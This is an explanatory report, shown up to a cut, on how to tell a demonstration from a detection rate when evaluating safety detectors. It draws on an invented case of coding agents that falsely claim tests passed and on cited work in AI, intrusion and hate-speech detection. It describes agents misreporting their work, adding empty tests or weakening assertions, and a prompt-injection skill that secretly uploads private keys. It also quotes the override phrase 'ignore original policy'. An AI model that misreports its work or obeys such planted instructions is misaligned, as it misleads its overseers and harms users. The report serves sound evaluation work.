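# Synthetic fixtures in safety evaluations: telling a demonstration from a detection rate

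## Detectors, fixtures and detection rates

Developers of AI systems use detectors to find unsafe behaviour. A detector is an automatic check that reads a text, a log or a model's internal state and flags it if something looks wrong. The rest of this report uses the following invented example.

A software company lets AI agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands by themselves, work on its code. Some agents report that their tests passed when they have run none, so an engineer writes a rule to catch them. The rule checks each transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and ran. It flags the transcript if the agent's messages contain a phrase such as "tests passed" or "all tests pass" but the log contains no known test command, such as the one that starts pytest, a common Python testing program. To test the rule, the engineer writes 40 transcripts in which an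 agent claims passing tests and the log contains no test command. The rule flags all 40, and she reports "100% detection".

Her count is correct, but she didn't test whether the rule catches every agent that makes a false claim about its tests. Most readers will think it does if they see a percentage next to the word "detection".

### The terms, applied to the example

The engineer's detector is a rule, a fixed condition that somebody wrote by hand. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples, probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) or second language models acting as judges. People in AI safety use detectors to screen tool output before an agent acts on it, moderate content, audit agent logs, as in the example, and look for deception.

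Every detector has an operating concept, which describes what signal it reads, what it matches and what happens when it fires. The engineer's rule reads messages and commands, matches transcripts where a phrase appears but a command is missing, and queues them for a human reviewer.

The 40 transcripts are fixtures, fixed test inputs that a person or a model writes so that the right output is known in advance. They are also rule-derived, meaning that the engineer wrote them from the pattern the rule detects, so a perfect score was almost certain.

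But she is using the pattern to find a behaviour. A transcript is a true case if the agent claims that its tests passed when no test that checks the work has passed. For this rule, every other transcript is a harmless case. The rule can miss a true case when an agent runs an empty test and reports success, because the log contains a test command. It can also flag a harmless case, such as when an agent runs the tests through a script whose name is not in the rule and reports the result truthfully.

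In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) labelled the claims that agents made to developers about finished work. They called a claim unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established. A missing test was not enough by itself. Under their definition, the engineer's pattern would be a reason to investigate, and a reviewer would still have to decide whether the claim was unfaithful.

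With true and harmless cases on one side and flags on the other, there are four possible outcomes:

- A true positive is a true case that the rule flags.
- A false negative is a true case that it misses.
- A false positive is a harmless case that it flags.
- A true negative is a harmless case that it leaves alone.

Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,000 of the company's transcripts from one month without seeing the rule's flags, and finds 50 true cases. The rule flags 30 when run on the same transcripts.

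| | True case | Harmless case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false positives, FP) | 30 |
| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives, FN) | 940 (true negatives, TN) | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four quantities come out of this table:

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 20/50 = 40%. This is the share of true cases that the rule flags. Other names for it are sensitivity, recall and true-positive rate.
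- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 10/950, or about 1.1%. This is the share of harmless cases that the rule flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 20/30, or about 67%. This is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / all cases = 50/1,000 = 5%. This is the share of all cases that are true cases.

Detection rate and precision have the same numerator, and people confuse them. A reviewer who works through the queue sees that 67% of the flags are right, so the rule looks decent, but she doesn't see the 30 false claims that the rule didn't flag.

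All four numbers come from one company in one month. A rate's target population is the set of real cases to which it should apply, in a stated setting and period. In the example, that might be all agent transcripts at the company in the month the reviewer read. It could also be the transcripts from later months, which would be more useful but riskier.

In the same table, the engineer's own test gives 40 true positives and zeros in the other three cells. Detection rate, precision and prevalence are all 100%, the last two only because she included nothing but true cases. The false-positive rate is 0/0, which is undefined. A rule that flagged every transcript would have produced the same table. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), on software that writes detection rules from simulated attacks, makes a related point about its own main measure, the share of attacks for which a template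 yields any rule. A trivial template that matched every category with a bare keyword search would reach 100% and be useless.

*Truthgate* (2026) reports a pilot that shows why the empty column matters. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on coding tasks that a contradictory test made impossible. A label based only on the agent's recorded actions marked nine runs as false claims of completion. All nine were false positives, because the agent had edited the contradictory test and disclosed the edit. The label was much like the engineer's check, and a test set made only of transcripts with real false claims would not have revealed these errors.

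### An existence claim and a rate claim

A demonstration is a test showing that a detector's method works on at least some stated cases. It supports the claim that the detector flags some cases of that kind. A detection rate instead supports the claim that the detector flags a share r of the true cases in population P.

One flagged transcript is enough to establish the first. The engineer has 40, and if they differ in interesting ways, she has also learned something about the range of inputs the rule can handle.

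In the second claim, r is the fraction of true cases in P that the detector flags, so P has to be specified. There are then two ways to get r. One can find every true case in P and count how many the detector flags, as the imaginary reviewer did, or one can draw a sample from P by a method that gives each case a known chance of selection, label it, and estimate r within a margin of error. The 40 transcripts allow neither, because no agent produced them. They do not come from any population of agent transcripts, and a real transcript had no chance of being included.

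The fixture results constrain r very little. Suppose the agents at each of two companies will make 200 false claims about tests next month. At the first company, nearly all the claims take the plain form, and the rule would catch 180, a detection rate of 90%. At the second, the agents phrase things differently or run tests that check nothing, and the rule would catch 4, a rate of 2%. The engineer's fixtures give 40 out of 40 in both cases, since neither company's agents influenced what she wrote. Writing 4,000 fixtures instead of 40 would not change this. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives the same warning for medicine, that adding more subjects does nothing to reduce bias, while choosing the right subjects may.

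*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a real case very close to the invented one. Canale and Soulis built a detector that finds unapproved AI agents on Windows computers and tested it on 12 synthetic agents they had made and 9 benign programs. It detected all 12 agents in most of the repeated runs and flagged none of the benign programs, so precision and detection rate both came to 100%. They write that the numbers "describe the bench, not a population". They had used some of the test cases to correct the detector's earlier errors, and they scanned each agent in the seconds after it started, when conditions favoured detection. Precision also depended on how many look-alike programs they had chosen to include. In a separate experiment, a scan detected an intermittently active agent about one time in three. They propose a field study to measure the false-positive rate on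 a real population. They still use the bench results to claim which kinds of agent each detector can and cannot detect, which is the sort of claim a bench can support.

Yang and colleagues sampled from a population of real conversations between developers and coding agents, collected in SWE-chat. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each session that had one. After exclusions, they labelled 435 reports. They scored their detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports, and it flagged 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, with a precision of 90.93%. The language model that the detector uses flagged 59.71% when it was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

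The researchers concede that the labels behind those figures may share errors with the detector. The sessions come from public repositories whose developers had agreed to logging, and nobody has tested whether the results carry over to company code. The researchers also found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), but they decline to call this the prevalence in the whole collection, partly because taking one report per session gave reports unequal chances of selection. These limitations affect how well the figures describe a population of reports. The engineer's 100% doesn't come from a sample of any population, so it can't be used to estimate a detection rate in one.

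Medical researchers have long used this distinction. Under the FDA guidance, study subjects should represent the test's intended use population. The guidance also describes how a study limited to the very healthy and the severely ill omits the difficult cases in between and so makes the test look better than it is. The epidemiologist David Sackett divided the validation of a diagnostic test into four phases, which *Protocol for determining the diagnostic validity of physical examination maneuvers* summarises. In the first two phases, researchers already know the patients' diagnoses, and a good result shows promise only under ideal circumstances. The engineer is at the first phase, and patients whose diagnosis is uncertain are not included until the third.

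Medical authors also have a checklist, *STARD 2015*, under which they state a test's intended use so that readers can interpret its accuracy figures. They should also state where and when they found their participants, and whether these formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. Many omit these details about participants. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* covered 66 articles from 2015 and 2019, of which 47 gave the type of series and 39 gave the place and dates.

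### How a false claim gets past the rule

These distinctions matter because agents don't always make false claims in the form the engineer had in mind. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared the final messages of coding agents with their command logs and looked for, among other things, claims that tests pass from agents that had run none. The published count pools this with two other lapses, failing to mention a destructive command and saying almost nothing after editing files. Google's Gemini CLI committed one of the three in 5 of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most of the fourteen configurations never did. The engineer's exact pattern therefore probably does occur, but it is probably not common.

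An agent can also report success in words the rule doesn't look for. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a linter (a program that checks code for style and formatting errors), filtered the output to a single summary line, and announced "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The rule would not have flagged the message, because "All clean" contains neither "test" nor "passed". The engineer can add the phrase to her list, but she would have to do the same for each new wording.

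The rule searches only the messages an agent sends while it works, so it can also miss a false claim made elsewhere. Agents write progress files for the next session, commit messages, and descriptions of their changes for a reviewer. An agent that writes "all tests pass" only in one of these makes the same false claim to the person who relies on it.

The most worrying way to evade rules of this kind is to run a test command that tests nothing, because the log then looks as it should.

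A rule triggered by a command cannot detect that the command is missing. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) lists real forms of this among the ways agents get passes they have not earned: they weaken the assertions in test files, add "semantically empty tests", or narrow the scope of a check to avoid failures they know about. Yang and colleagues found a milder form, in which an agent tested a plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The agent then assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

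An agent may also make a claim in good faith that rests on poor tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software features over several stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Whether the rest are true cases depends on the definition. Under the one given above, a transcript probably wouldn't count if a weak test checked some of the work, but a stricter company might count it. The company has to settle this before it starts counting, because the choice changes the denominator.

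*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) in effect implements the engineer's rule. Cuadron and Gupta used fixed text patterns to decide whether an agent had run tests and whether it had claimed success, then compared the results with a language model's labels on requests they had not used to write the patterns. On 20 such requests, the patterns for actions agreed with all 100 labels. They had to revise the pattern for success claims, which then agreed with the labels on 18 of 20 further requests, so commands seem easier to match than prose.

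They then applied the patterns to 300 submissions that agents had presented as complete but that failed hidden tests. In 99.7% of them, the agent had run some kind of test, if only a short script of assertions. In 61.3%, the last test run had passed and the agent had ended by claiming success. A rule that fires only when an agent has run no tests could have fired on only one of the 300 submissions.

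## Checking whether the test cases came from the detector's rules

The engineer could have predicted her score of 40 out of 40 before she ran the test. The same fault is harder to see when only some of a test set's cases come from the detector's rules, or when the cases come from them indirectly.

### How rule-derived fixtures raise a score

The engineer's rule flags every transcript in a region, and the detection rate r is the share of the company's true cases that fall inside that region. She wrote only fixtures that fall inside it, so their expected score is 1 regardless of r.

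Many test sets are mixtures. Suppose that a share w of the true cases in a set are rule-derived fixtures and the rest are independent cases, whose selection and labels owe nothing to the detector. The rule flags all the fixtures and, on average, a share r of the independent cases. The expected score S is then

S = w × 1 + (1 − w) × r = w + (1 − w)r

Say the engineer adds 60 independent true cases to her 40 fixtures, and the rule flags all 40 fixtures and 30 of the independent cases. The pooled rate is 70 out of 100, or 70%, but only the 50% rate on the independent cases can serve as an estimate of r. Anyone who knows w can recover this estimate from the pooled rate, since r = (S − w)/(1 − w) = (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5. A reader who sees only "70%" can't, because r could be anything from 0 to 70% depending on w.

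The fixtures add w(1 − r) to the score, so they flatter poor detectors the most:

| Real detection rate r | Score with no fixtures | Score with 40% fixtures | Score with 80% fixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 46% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

In the last column, a detector that misses nine true cases in ten looks only a little worse than one that misses one in ten. If the rule misses a few of the fixtures, perhaps because the author wrote them from memory, the 1 in the formula becomes the share of fixtures the rule flags, and the effect is slightly weaker.

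### Testing one detector with another's rules

In *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing* (2003), Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer deliberately generated test cases from one detector's rules to test a different detector. The detectors were intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for attacks. Many of these systems use signatures, which are written patterns such as a port number together with a string of characters.

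The researchers' program read the signatures of Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system, and built a random network packet to satisfy each one. It could translate 1,055 of the 1,243 signatures. The researchers set aside 106 of those because Snort did not consistently raise the matching alert. On the remaining 949, Snort raised the correct alert every time in 100 runs. No other result was possible, because the researchers had built the packets from the signatures and then kept only the signatures that worked. The 100% also depended on leaving Snort's connection tracking off. The program sent TCP packets without opening a connection first, and Snort ignored all of them when the researchers switched tracking on. TCP packets made up the traffic for 739 of the 949 signatures.

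The researchers then sent the same traffic to Net Prowler, a commercial system whose signatures they could not obtain. On average, it raised alerts for 10.7% of the signatures used to generate the traffic. None of the packets carried a working attack, so this figure isn't a detection rate, and Mutz and colleagues count the alerts as false positives. They thought the figure might be low because Net Prowler was better at telling imitations from attacks, or because it had no signatures for these attacks.

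To find out, they ran seven real attacks that Snort had signatures for. Snort raised alerts on both the real and synthetic versions of all seven. Net Prowler missed five of the real attacks, which suggests it lacked signatures for them. It also detected one real attack but not its synthetic version, so for that attack it probably distinguished real from synthetic better than Snort did. Seven attacks are too few to support further conclusions.

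Mutz and colleagues write that nobody should use their program to measure false-positive or false-negative rates. They had no measure of how closely the signatures match real attacks, which quantitative conclusions would require. The design can test whether a detector follows its own rules and how far another detector responds to the same patterns, and it can also expose faults. While looking into the 106 mismatches, the researchers found that Snort stopped at the first signature that matched. They added 13 characters to a working attack and set its source port to a fixed value. With its rules in a certain order, Snort then reported an attempt to take over a machine as minor activity.

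### How the rules get into a test set

The simplest way to derive test cases from a detector's rules is to copy text from them. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* reports one test in which each positive log line contained the first keyword of the rule under test, and all 15 rules fired. The paper calls this measurement "self-referential" and uses it only to confirm that the test program works.

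Test cases can overlap with a detector's rules even if their author copied nothing. If the engineer had written her transcripts first and the rule a week later, she would have drawn on the same mental list of ways to claim that tests passed. "All clean", the phrase from the real session that Yang and colleagues describe, would probably have appeared in neither. The same problem can arise if she asks a language model for phrases to put in the rule and later asks it to write test transcripts, because it may well use the same phrases both times. A classifier has this problem if one model writes both its training and test examples.

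Sometimes the detector and the test set share texts. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector of prompt injection, which is text that hides instructions in a language model's input. One stage of the detector compares each input with 561 distinct reference texts, and 412 of these also appeared word for word in the test set. Among malicious texts in their original form, the detector flagged 92.41% of those that were also reference texts and 83.18% of the others. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap. The obvious check, deleting every shared record and comparing overall detection rates, would not have revealed this gap. The rate only changed from 94.77% to 94.94%, because most of the shared records were of the kind that the detector found hardest.

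Rules can also be written to fit the test cases. The first rules in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* fired on none of 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The rules looked for phrases typical of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), but the AdvBench prompts ask for harmful things in plain prose. The author rewrote the rules, adding words such as "phishing" and "malware", and the new version fired on 30 of the same 50 prompts. The paper still describes these prompts as held out, but that was true only for the first version, since the second was written because the first failed on them. In a real log-search system, the new rules fired on 15 of the 50 AdvBench prompts and on 7 of 50 prompts from another collection, HarmBench. HarmBench covers more topics, which may explain part of the gap between those two results.

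Fixing a rule after it fails is acceptable, but the case that exposed the error can then show only that the fix works. Canale and Soulis corrected their detector this way, and they write that the benign program behind one correction "is no longer a fair test".

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. It examines how detection rules accumulate exceptions, using a detector that picks out the edits that add them. The researchers revised the detector's definitions twice after seeing output that looked wrong. They then drew 60 edits that the detector had classed as exceptions and 60 that it had not, shuffled them, and checked the detector against labels made by hand.

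Labels can make a test circular even if the cases are real, because a detector that decides which cases count as true can't miss any. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a benchmark for methods that audit AI agents. In one task, the method reads what an agent is supposed to do and which capabilities it has, then flags those the agent doesn't need. For three of the six data sources, two language models supplied the labels, and a capability was labeled unneeded only if both models flagged it. Each model had therefore flagged every capability labeled unneeded, so its detection rate on those sources is 1.000 by construction.

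Zhao and colleagues compared the two models that made the labels with a third model that had taken no part in the labelling. They used F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R). On the 656 agent configurations that every method had judged, the label makers scored 0.824 and 0.955, and the third model scored 0.703. The researchers attribute part of the gap to how they made the labels, and use only the third model as a baseline. They add that models from different companies may share preferences, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

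Checking a detector against a similar tool can also leave its misses unnoticed. Canale and Soulis compared their detector's findings on a real workstation with those of a separate inventory script, and the two agreed on all nine expected entries. The script shares no code with the detector but reads the same kinds of sources, so both could miss an AI tool that leaves no trace there. Canale and Soulis describe the comparison as a cross-check of the detector's logic, not an independent ground truth.

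Human reviewers who can't see the detector's output avoid this problem. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), reviewers labelled 81 model outputs using only the text and the definitions. Their labels exposed five false positives. In four of these, the detector had stripped certain lines down to nothing and mistaken the result for a list that had collapsed into repetition. However, the paper used the detector's results to choose the 81 outputs, so it presents its figures as true of that sample only. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detection, has the same limitation. Two raters who saw no detector scores agreed on 38 of 39 cases, but the detection rate can't be estimated from those cases because of how they were selected.

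The choice of harmless cases can distort the false-positive rate in a similar way. If an author picks cases that look nothing like the behaviour, the detector will flag none of them, however often it raises false alarms in practice. Canale and Soulis included three "behavioural twins", programs that act just like one of their agents but connect to a service that has nothing to do with AI. They also tested two simple rules that flag programs for holding an encrypted connection and running shell commands. Each rule flagged four of the nine benign programs (the three twins and a package installation), a false-positive rate of 44%. Without those four programs, the rate would have been 0 out of 5.

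### Checking files and authors

The file history is the easiest place to start. It shows when somebody first committed each fixture and the rule that flags it, and what edits followed. A fixture that is newer than the rule and repeats its wording counts as rule-derived. If somebody edited the rule between a run the fixture failed and one it passed, the rule has been fitted to the fixture. That fixture is still useful for catching the same error if it comes back, but it belongs with the w in the formula.

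The order in which a fixture and a rule were committed can't show that the fixture is independent of the rule. Someone may have based a newer fixture on the rule, or based the rule on an older fixture. If both were added in the same commit, the history doesn't show which was written first.

Comparing the texts may fill gaps in the documentation of how they were made. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş no longer had the script that had expanded their test set, which produced 3,281 of the 5,000 records by placing other texts in fixed wrappers. They compared texts and traced 3,240 of these records back to an original. They concluded that the 5,000 records contain at most 1,286 independent units.

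The next question is who wrote the rules, the fixtures and the labels. If one person wrote all three, the safest assumption is that the fixtures depend on the rules. If different people wrote them, it matters whether the fixture writer had read the rules or watched the detector run. If a language model generated the fixtures, its prompt is worth reading because it may contain the rules or a summary of them. Copying is unlikely if the writers had no access to each other's work, but they may still have relied on the same published list of attack phrases.

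### Changing the rules and rewriting the cases

If the records are incomplete, it can help to rerun the detector with one rule switched off at a time and note which fixtures fail. Suppose that 25 of the engineer's transcripts contain only "tests passed" and 15 contain only "all tests pass". When she deletes the second phrase from the detector, only those 15 fail, and when she restores it and deletes the first, only the other 25 fail. This clean split suggests that she wrote a set of fixtures for each phrase. In real transcripts, some would probably contain both phrases, and one phrase would probably account for most of the flags.

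A messy result is weak evidence that the fixtures were written independently of the detector's rules, though, because a fixture built from one rule can trigger a different one. Mutz and colleagues generated every packet in their experiment from a known signature, yet some packets set off a different signature. In one case, the original signature required the string "88", and the random padding before it happened to contain "13", which matched another signature.

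Rewriting the cases takes more work but is more informative. Someone who has not seen the rules gets the definition of the behaviour and the bare facts of each fixture, for example that the agent ran no tests but told the user they had passed. That person writes a new transcript with the same facts, and a second person confirms that it is still a true case. If the engineer's rule flags 14 of the 40 new transcripts, it caught the original versions of the other 26 only because of how she had worded them. If it flags 38, the rule handles a wider range of wording than her own, and the demonstration covers more. Neither 14/40 nor 38/40 is a detection rate, because a person wrote the new transcripts and they are not a sample of what the company's agents produce.

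For harmless cases, she can keep the wording and change the facts. The agent still writes "all tests pass", but now it has run them through a script that the rule doesn't cover. If the rule flags the new transcript, she has found a false positive. Canale and Soulis's behavioural twins use the same principle.

### Baselines that ignore the behaviour

The remaining checks use the same test set to score a baseline that plainly can't recognise the behaviour. If the baseline does as well as the detector, the detector's score is no evidence that the detector recognises the behaviour.

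The simplest baseline flags everything. Its detection rate is always 1 and its precision equals the prevalence p in the test set, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). In the CatchBench task on unneeded capabilities, 43% of capabilities are unneeded, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.601. A scanner that combines five rules reached 0.654, most of which can be achieved by flagging everything. On one of the six sources, the best method only tied with this baseline, at 0.574.

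A construction-only baseline uses only traces of how the test set was assembled, such as each case's length, file name, position or opening words. Zhao and colleagues found such a trace in their own data. One of their six sources contains 340 configurations from InjecAgent, a collection of prompt-injection attacks. The script that prepared these configurations always listed the attacker's tools after the one the user needed. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names or permissions, found all 510 excess capabilities and raised no false alarms.

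Its F1 on that source was therefore 1.000. On two sources with real configurations it was 0.446 and 0.106, and flagging everything would have scored higher than 0.106. The third language model, which had not made any labels, scored 0.990 on the InjecAgent source. That score could have come from understanding what the tools were for or from picking up their order. Shuffling the tools would have removed this particular trace. The researchers also apply the check to planted faults (known faults inserted into real records) and don't count these as evidence if a construction-only baseline finds them trivially.

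The wrappers in the test set of Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also indicated whether a text was malicious. Four of the five appeared only around malicious texts and contained phrases such as "ignore original policy", and the fifth appeared only around harmless ones. A rule that checks only the opening words for the four malicious wrappers finds 72.84% of the malicious records with no false positives. That is the share of malicious records that have a wrapper, or w in the formula with r at 0. The researchers' rule engine, with 93 patterns, found 61.05% and produced false positives.

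Such a result shows only that a detector could score well by using the wrapper. To find out whether one does, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared each wrapped text with the same text on its own. Their full detector flagged 86.00% of the malicious texts alone and 97.99% when they were wrapped. Wrapping lowered the share of harmless texts flagged from 21.15% to 3.21%. Since the texts were otherwise identical, the wrapper must have caused these changes. On the distinct texts without wrappers, the detection rate was 85.84%, compared with 94.77% on the full set, and the false-positive rate was 21.13%, compared with 11.70%.

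When a baseline fails, its failure rules out only the trace that it uses. Zhao and colleagues looked for declaration order and found it, but a test set may contain traces that nobody has thought to look for.

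## Using fixtures to show that a detector works as designed

The engineer can use her 40 transcripts to check whether her detector runs properly, but not to measure its detection rate. The logging system has to save each transcript, and the detector has to separate the agent's messages from its commands. Then both searches, for phrases and for test commands, must return the right answer, and the flag has to reach the review queue. If a fixture goes in at the start and turns up in the queue, all of these steps worked for that transcript. She can also rerun the fixture after every software change to find out whether the change broke a step.

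A fixture tests only the steps it passes through. If the engineer runs the rule on a text file on her own computer, she learns nothing about the logging system or the queue.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

The engineer designed the rule to flag every transcript that contains a listed phrase but no test command, so a single miss proves that something is broken. Even after flagging forty such fixtures, the rule might miss the next for a new reason, such as a line break in the middle of "tests passed", because each pass rules out only the defects that would have made that fixture fail.

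A failure proves a defect only if the fixture is valid and the detector is meant to handle it. If the engineer mislabels a transcript or expects the rule to recognise a phrase that is not on its list, the failure shows a mistake in the test or a limit of the design. When the detector is a language model acting as a judge, she also needs to run each fixture several times, since the model may flag a transcript once and miss it the next time.

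### EICAR and GTUBE

Antivirus products have a standard fixture, a harmless 68-character file named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR). EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. Antivirus researchers created the file in the early 1990s. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a guideline from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), says they wanted something a helpdesk operator could read out over the telephone, so that a user could type it in and see whether the scanner reacted.

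Scanners react to the file because their makers agreed that they should. A scanner needs to check only that the file starts with the 68 characters, has nothing but blank characters after them, and is at most 128 characters long. A product that made only this check would pass. AMTSO therefore calls the file an installation check and warns that a pass doesn't prove the product detects any real viruses.

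A scanner that ignores the file isn't necessarily faulty either, since vendors don't have to support it. AMTSO also describes testers who altered the string to learn how scanners work. A scanner that ignores the altered file is working correctly, because that file is harmless and no longer the agreed one.

EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive, and inside a zip archive nested in another. All versions contain the same string, so if a scanner that supports the file detects the plain version but misses the zipped one, the fault is probably in how it opens archives.

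Until 2003, the agreed definition required only that a file start with the string. Somebody then wrote a worm that began with it, and many products reported the worm as the harmless test file. In response, EICAR and the vendors added the limits on length and on what may follow the string.

Spam filters have a similar fixture called GTUBE, the Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email. Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE* asks developers of spam filters to add a rule that recognises its 68-byte string. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, adds up points for signs of spam, and by default this string alone scores 1,000 points, enough to trigger the filter in any installation. A pass shows that mail goes through the filter and that the filter acts on a high score, but not whether its other rules recognise real spam.

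These rules fit their fixtures perfectly, which does no harm as long as nobody reports the result as a detection rate. Some testers came close to doing that when they used imitation viruses from Rosenthal's Virus Simulator to compare antivirus products. Vendors had to add detection for these files to avoid losing marks, so their scores could rise without their products detecting any more real viruses. The VB100 test lab uses the EICAR file more sensibly. *Throwback Thursday* (Grooten, 2018) explains that scanning this file is one of the first things the lab does after setting up a product, to check that the product works.

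### Synthetic events at Target

EICAR and GTUBE trigger rules that exist only for testing, but a company that writes its own detection rules can make a fixture for each one. In *Synthetics*, Hutelmyer (2022), an engineer at the American retailer Target, proposes this for the signatures that security teams use to search logs. To test a signature that detects visits to a certain web address, the team submits a fabricated log entry for such a visit. The test passes if the alerting system responds within a set time. The team repeats the test on a schedule because a signature that worked when it went live may later stop working.

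Hutelmyer names three assumptions that teams otherwise leave unchecked: the signature's logic is valid, alerts get through the pipeline, and the logs stay the same. A synthetic event tests the pipeline well. It can also reveal faulty syntax in the signature, but not a mistaken idea of what an attack looks like, because the team writes the event to match the signature.

Changes to the logs are harder to catch. Suppose a signature reads a field called X, and an update to the logging software renames the field Y. A handwritten event that still contains X will set off the alert, but real events no longer will. To notice the change, the team would have to generate the event with the same software that writes the real logs. The engineer could tell an agent to claim passing tests without running any, and repeat this whenever the agent software changes.

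A team can tag its synthetic events so that the alerting system ignores them or sends their alerts elsewhere, which spares analysts from false alerts. The test then no longer covers the route that ordinary alerts take. An attacker who learned the tag might also be able to use it to avoid detection, much as the worm used the EICAR string.

### Functional tests for language classifiers

A trained classifier has no list of phrases to copy into fixtures, so its testers need another way to choose cases. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList that starts from what the classifier should be able to do. Testers draw up a grid with one row for each capability, such as handling negation, names or typing errors. The columns hold three types of test:

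- A minimum functionality test uses simple labelled examples of one behaviour. Testers can produce many of them from a template, for instance by filling the gaps in "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" from word lists.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one place name with another, and fails if the classifier's output changes.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. If a tester adds "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline, the classifier shouldn't rate the tweet as more positive.

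The second and third types don't need labelled examples, so testers can run them on real texts.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. One test used sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90% to 100% of them. BERT, a research model, failed on 84.8%. These simple fixtures exposed a defect that was not apparent from BERT's average on real sentences, since it was right on 91.5% of the sentences with negation in a standard set of film reviews.

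They also gave 18 people two hours each to find faults in another classifier. Those without help found 2.2 serious faults on average. Those who received a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but most of the increase in faults found came with the list. With six people in each group, these averages are rough, but they suggest that testers should first decide which behaviours to cover.

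The same commercial classifiers passed a simple fairness test by rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the classifiers are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". They intend CheckList to complement benchmarks.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to hate speech. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Of their 29 tests, 18 contain different kinds of hateful text and 11 contain harmless text. They wrote each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, so "I hate immigrants" has the counterpart "I love immigrants". Five people checked the label of every case. If fewer than four agreed with a label, the researchers removed that case and all others from the same template, which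 left 3,728 cases.

The harmless counterparts show whether a classifier has learned more than a list of suspicious words. In a December 2020 test, Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, recognised 89.5% of the hateful cases but got only 48.2% of the harmless ones right. On sentences that negate a hateful statement, for example by saying that nobody in a group deserves to die, it was right 3.8% of the time. SiftNinja, another commercial tool, got 86.6% of the harmless cases right because it rarely flagged anything, but it found only 9.0% of the hateful ones, so each tool would have looked good if tested on only one kind of case.

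Overall, Perspective was right on 76.6% of the cases, but that figure depends on the researchers' decision to make 68.8% of them hateful. In the two sets of tweets they used to train other classifiers, about 5% to 6% were hateful. If 5% of the HateCheck cases had been hateful and Perspective had kept the same accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases, its overall score would have been about 50%.

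Röttger and colleagues write that a good result on a HateCheck test shows only that the classifier lacks a particular weakness. They recommend also testing on real hate speech, and would consider it a misuse of HateCheck to claim more from a good score.

Later work has extended both suites. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) keeps the harmless contrasts and covers ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies such functional tests to a general-purpose language model. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists further versions of CheckList for machine translation and clinical text.

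### AgentSpy's five scenarios

Detectors for AI agents can be tested in a similar way, with a live agent producing the records. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that runs an agent on an isolated virtual machine and records its system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Its security rules flag programs that read private keys, change files outside the agent's workspace, gain extra privileges, or contact hosts not on an approved list.

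They explain the method with their own example. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can use for a task. In the example, a skill contains an instruction to run a script that secretly uploads the user's private keys. The agent's log shows one command that ended normally. The system calls show a program opening a key file and connecting to an unknown host, and each action triggers a rule. This rule-derived fixture demonstrates why the detector reads system calls instead of the agent's log.

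For their evaluation, Bühler and colleagues used five cases from another group's benchmark, Skill-Inject, one for each type of attack: stealing data, destroying data, denial of service, malware, and installing a backdoor. They ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. They left any malicious script in the folder in both conditions.

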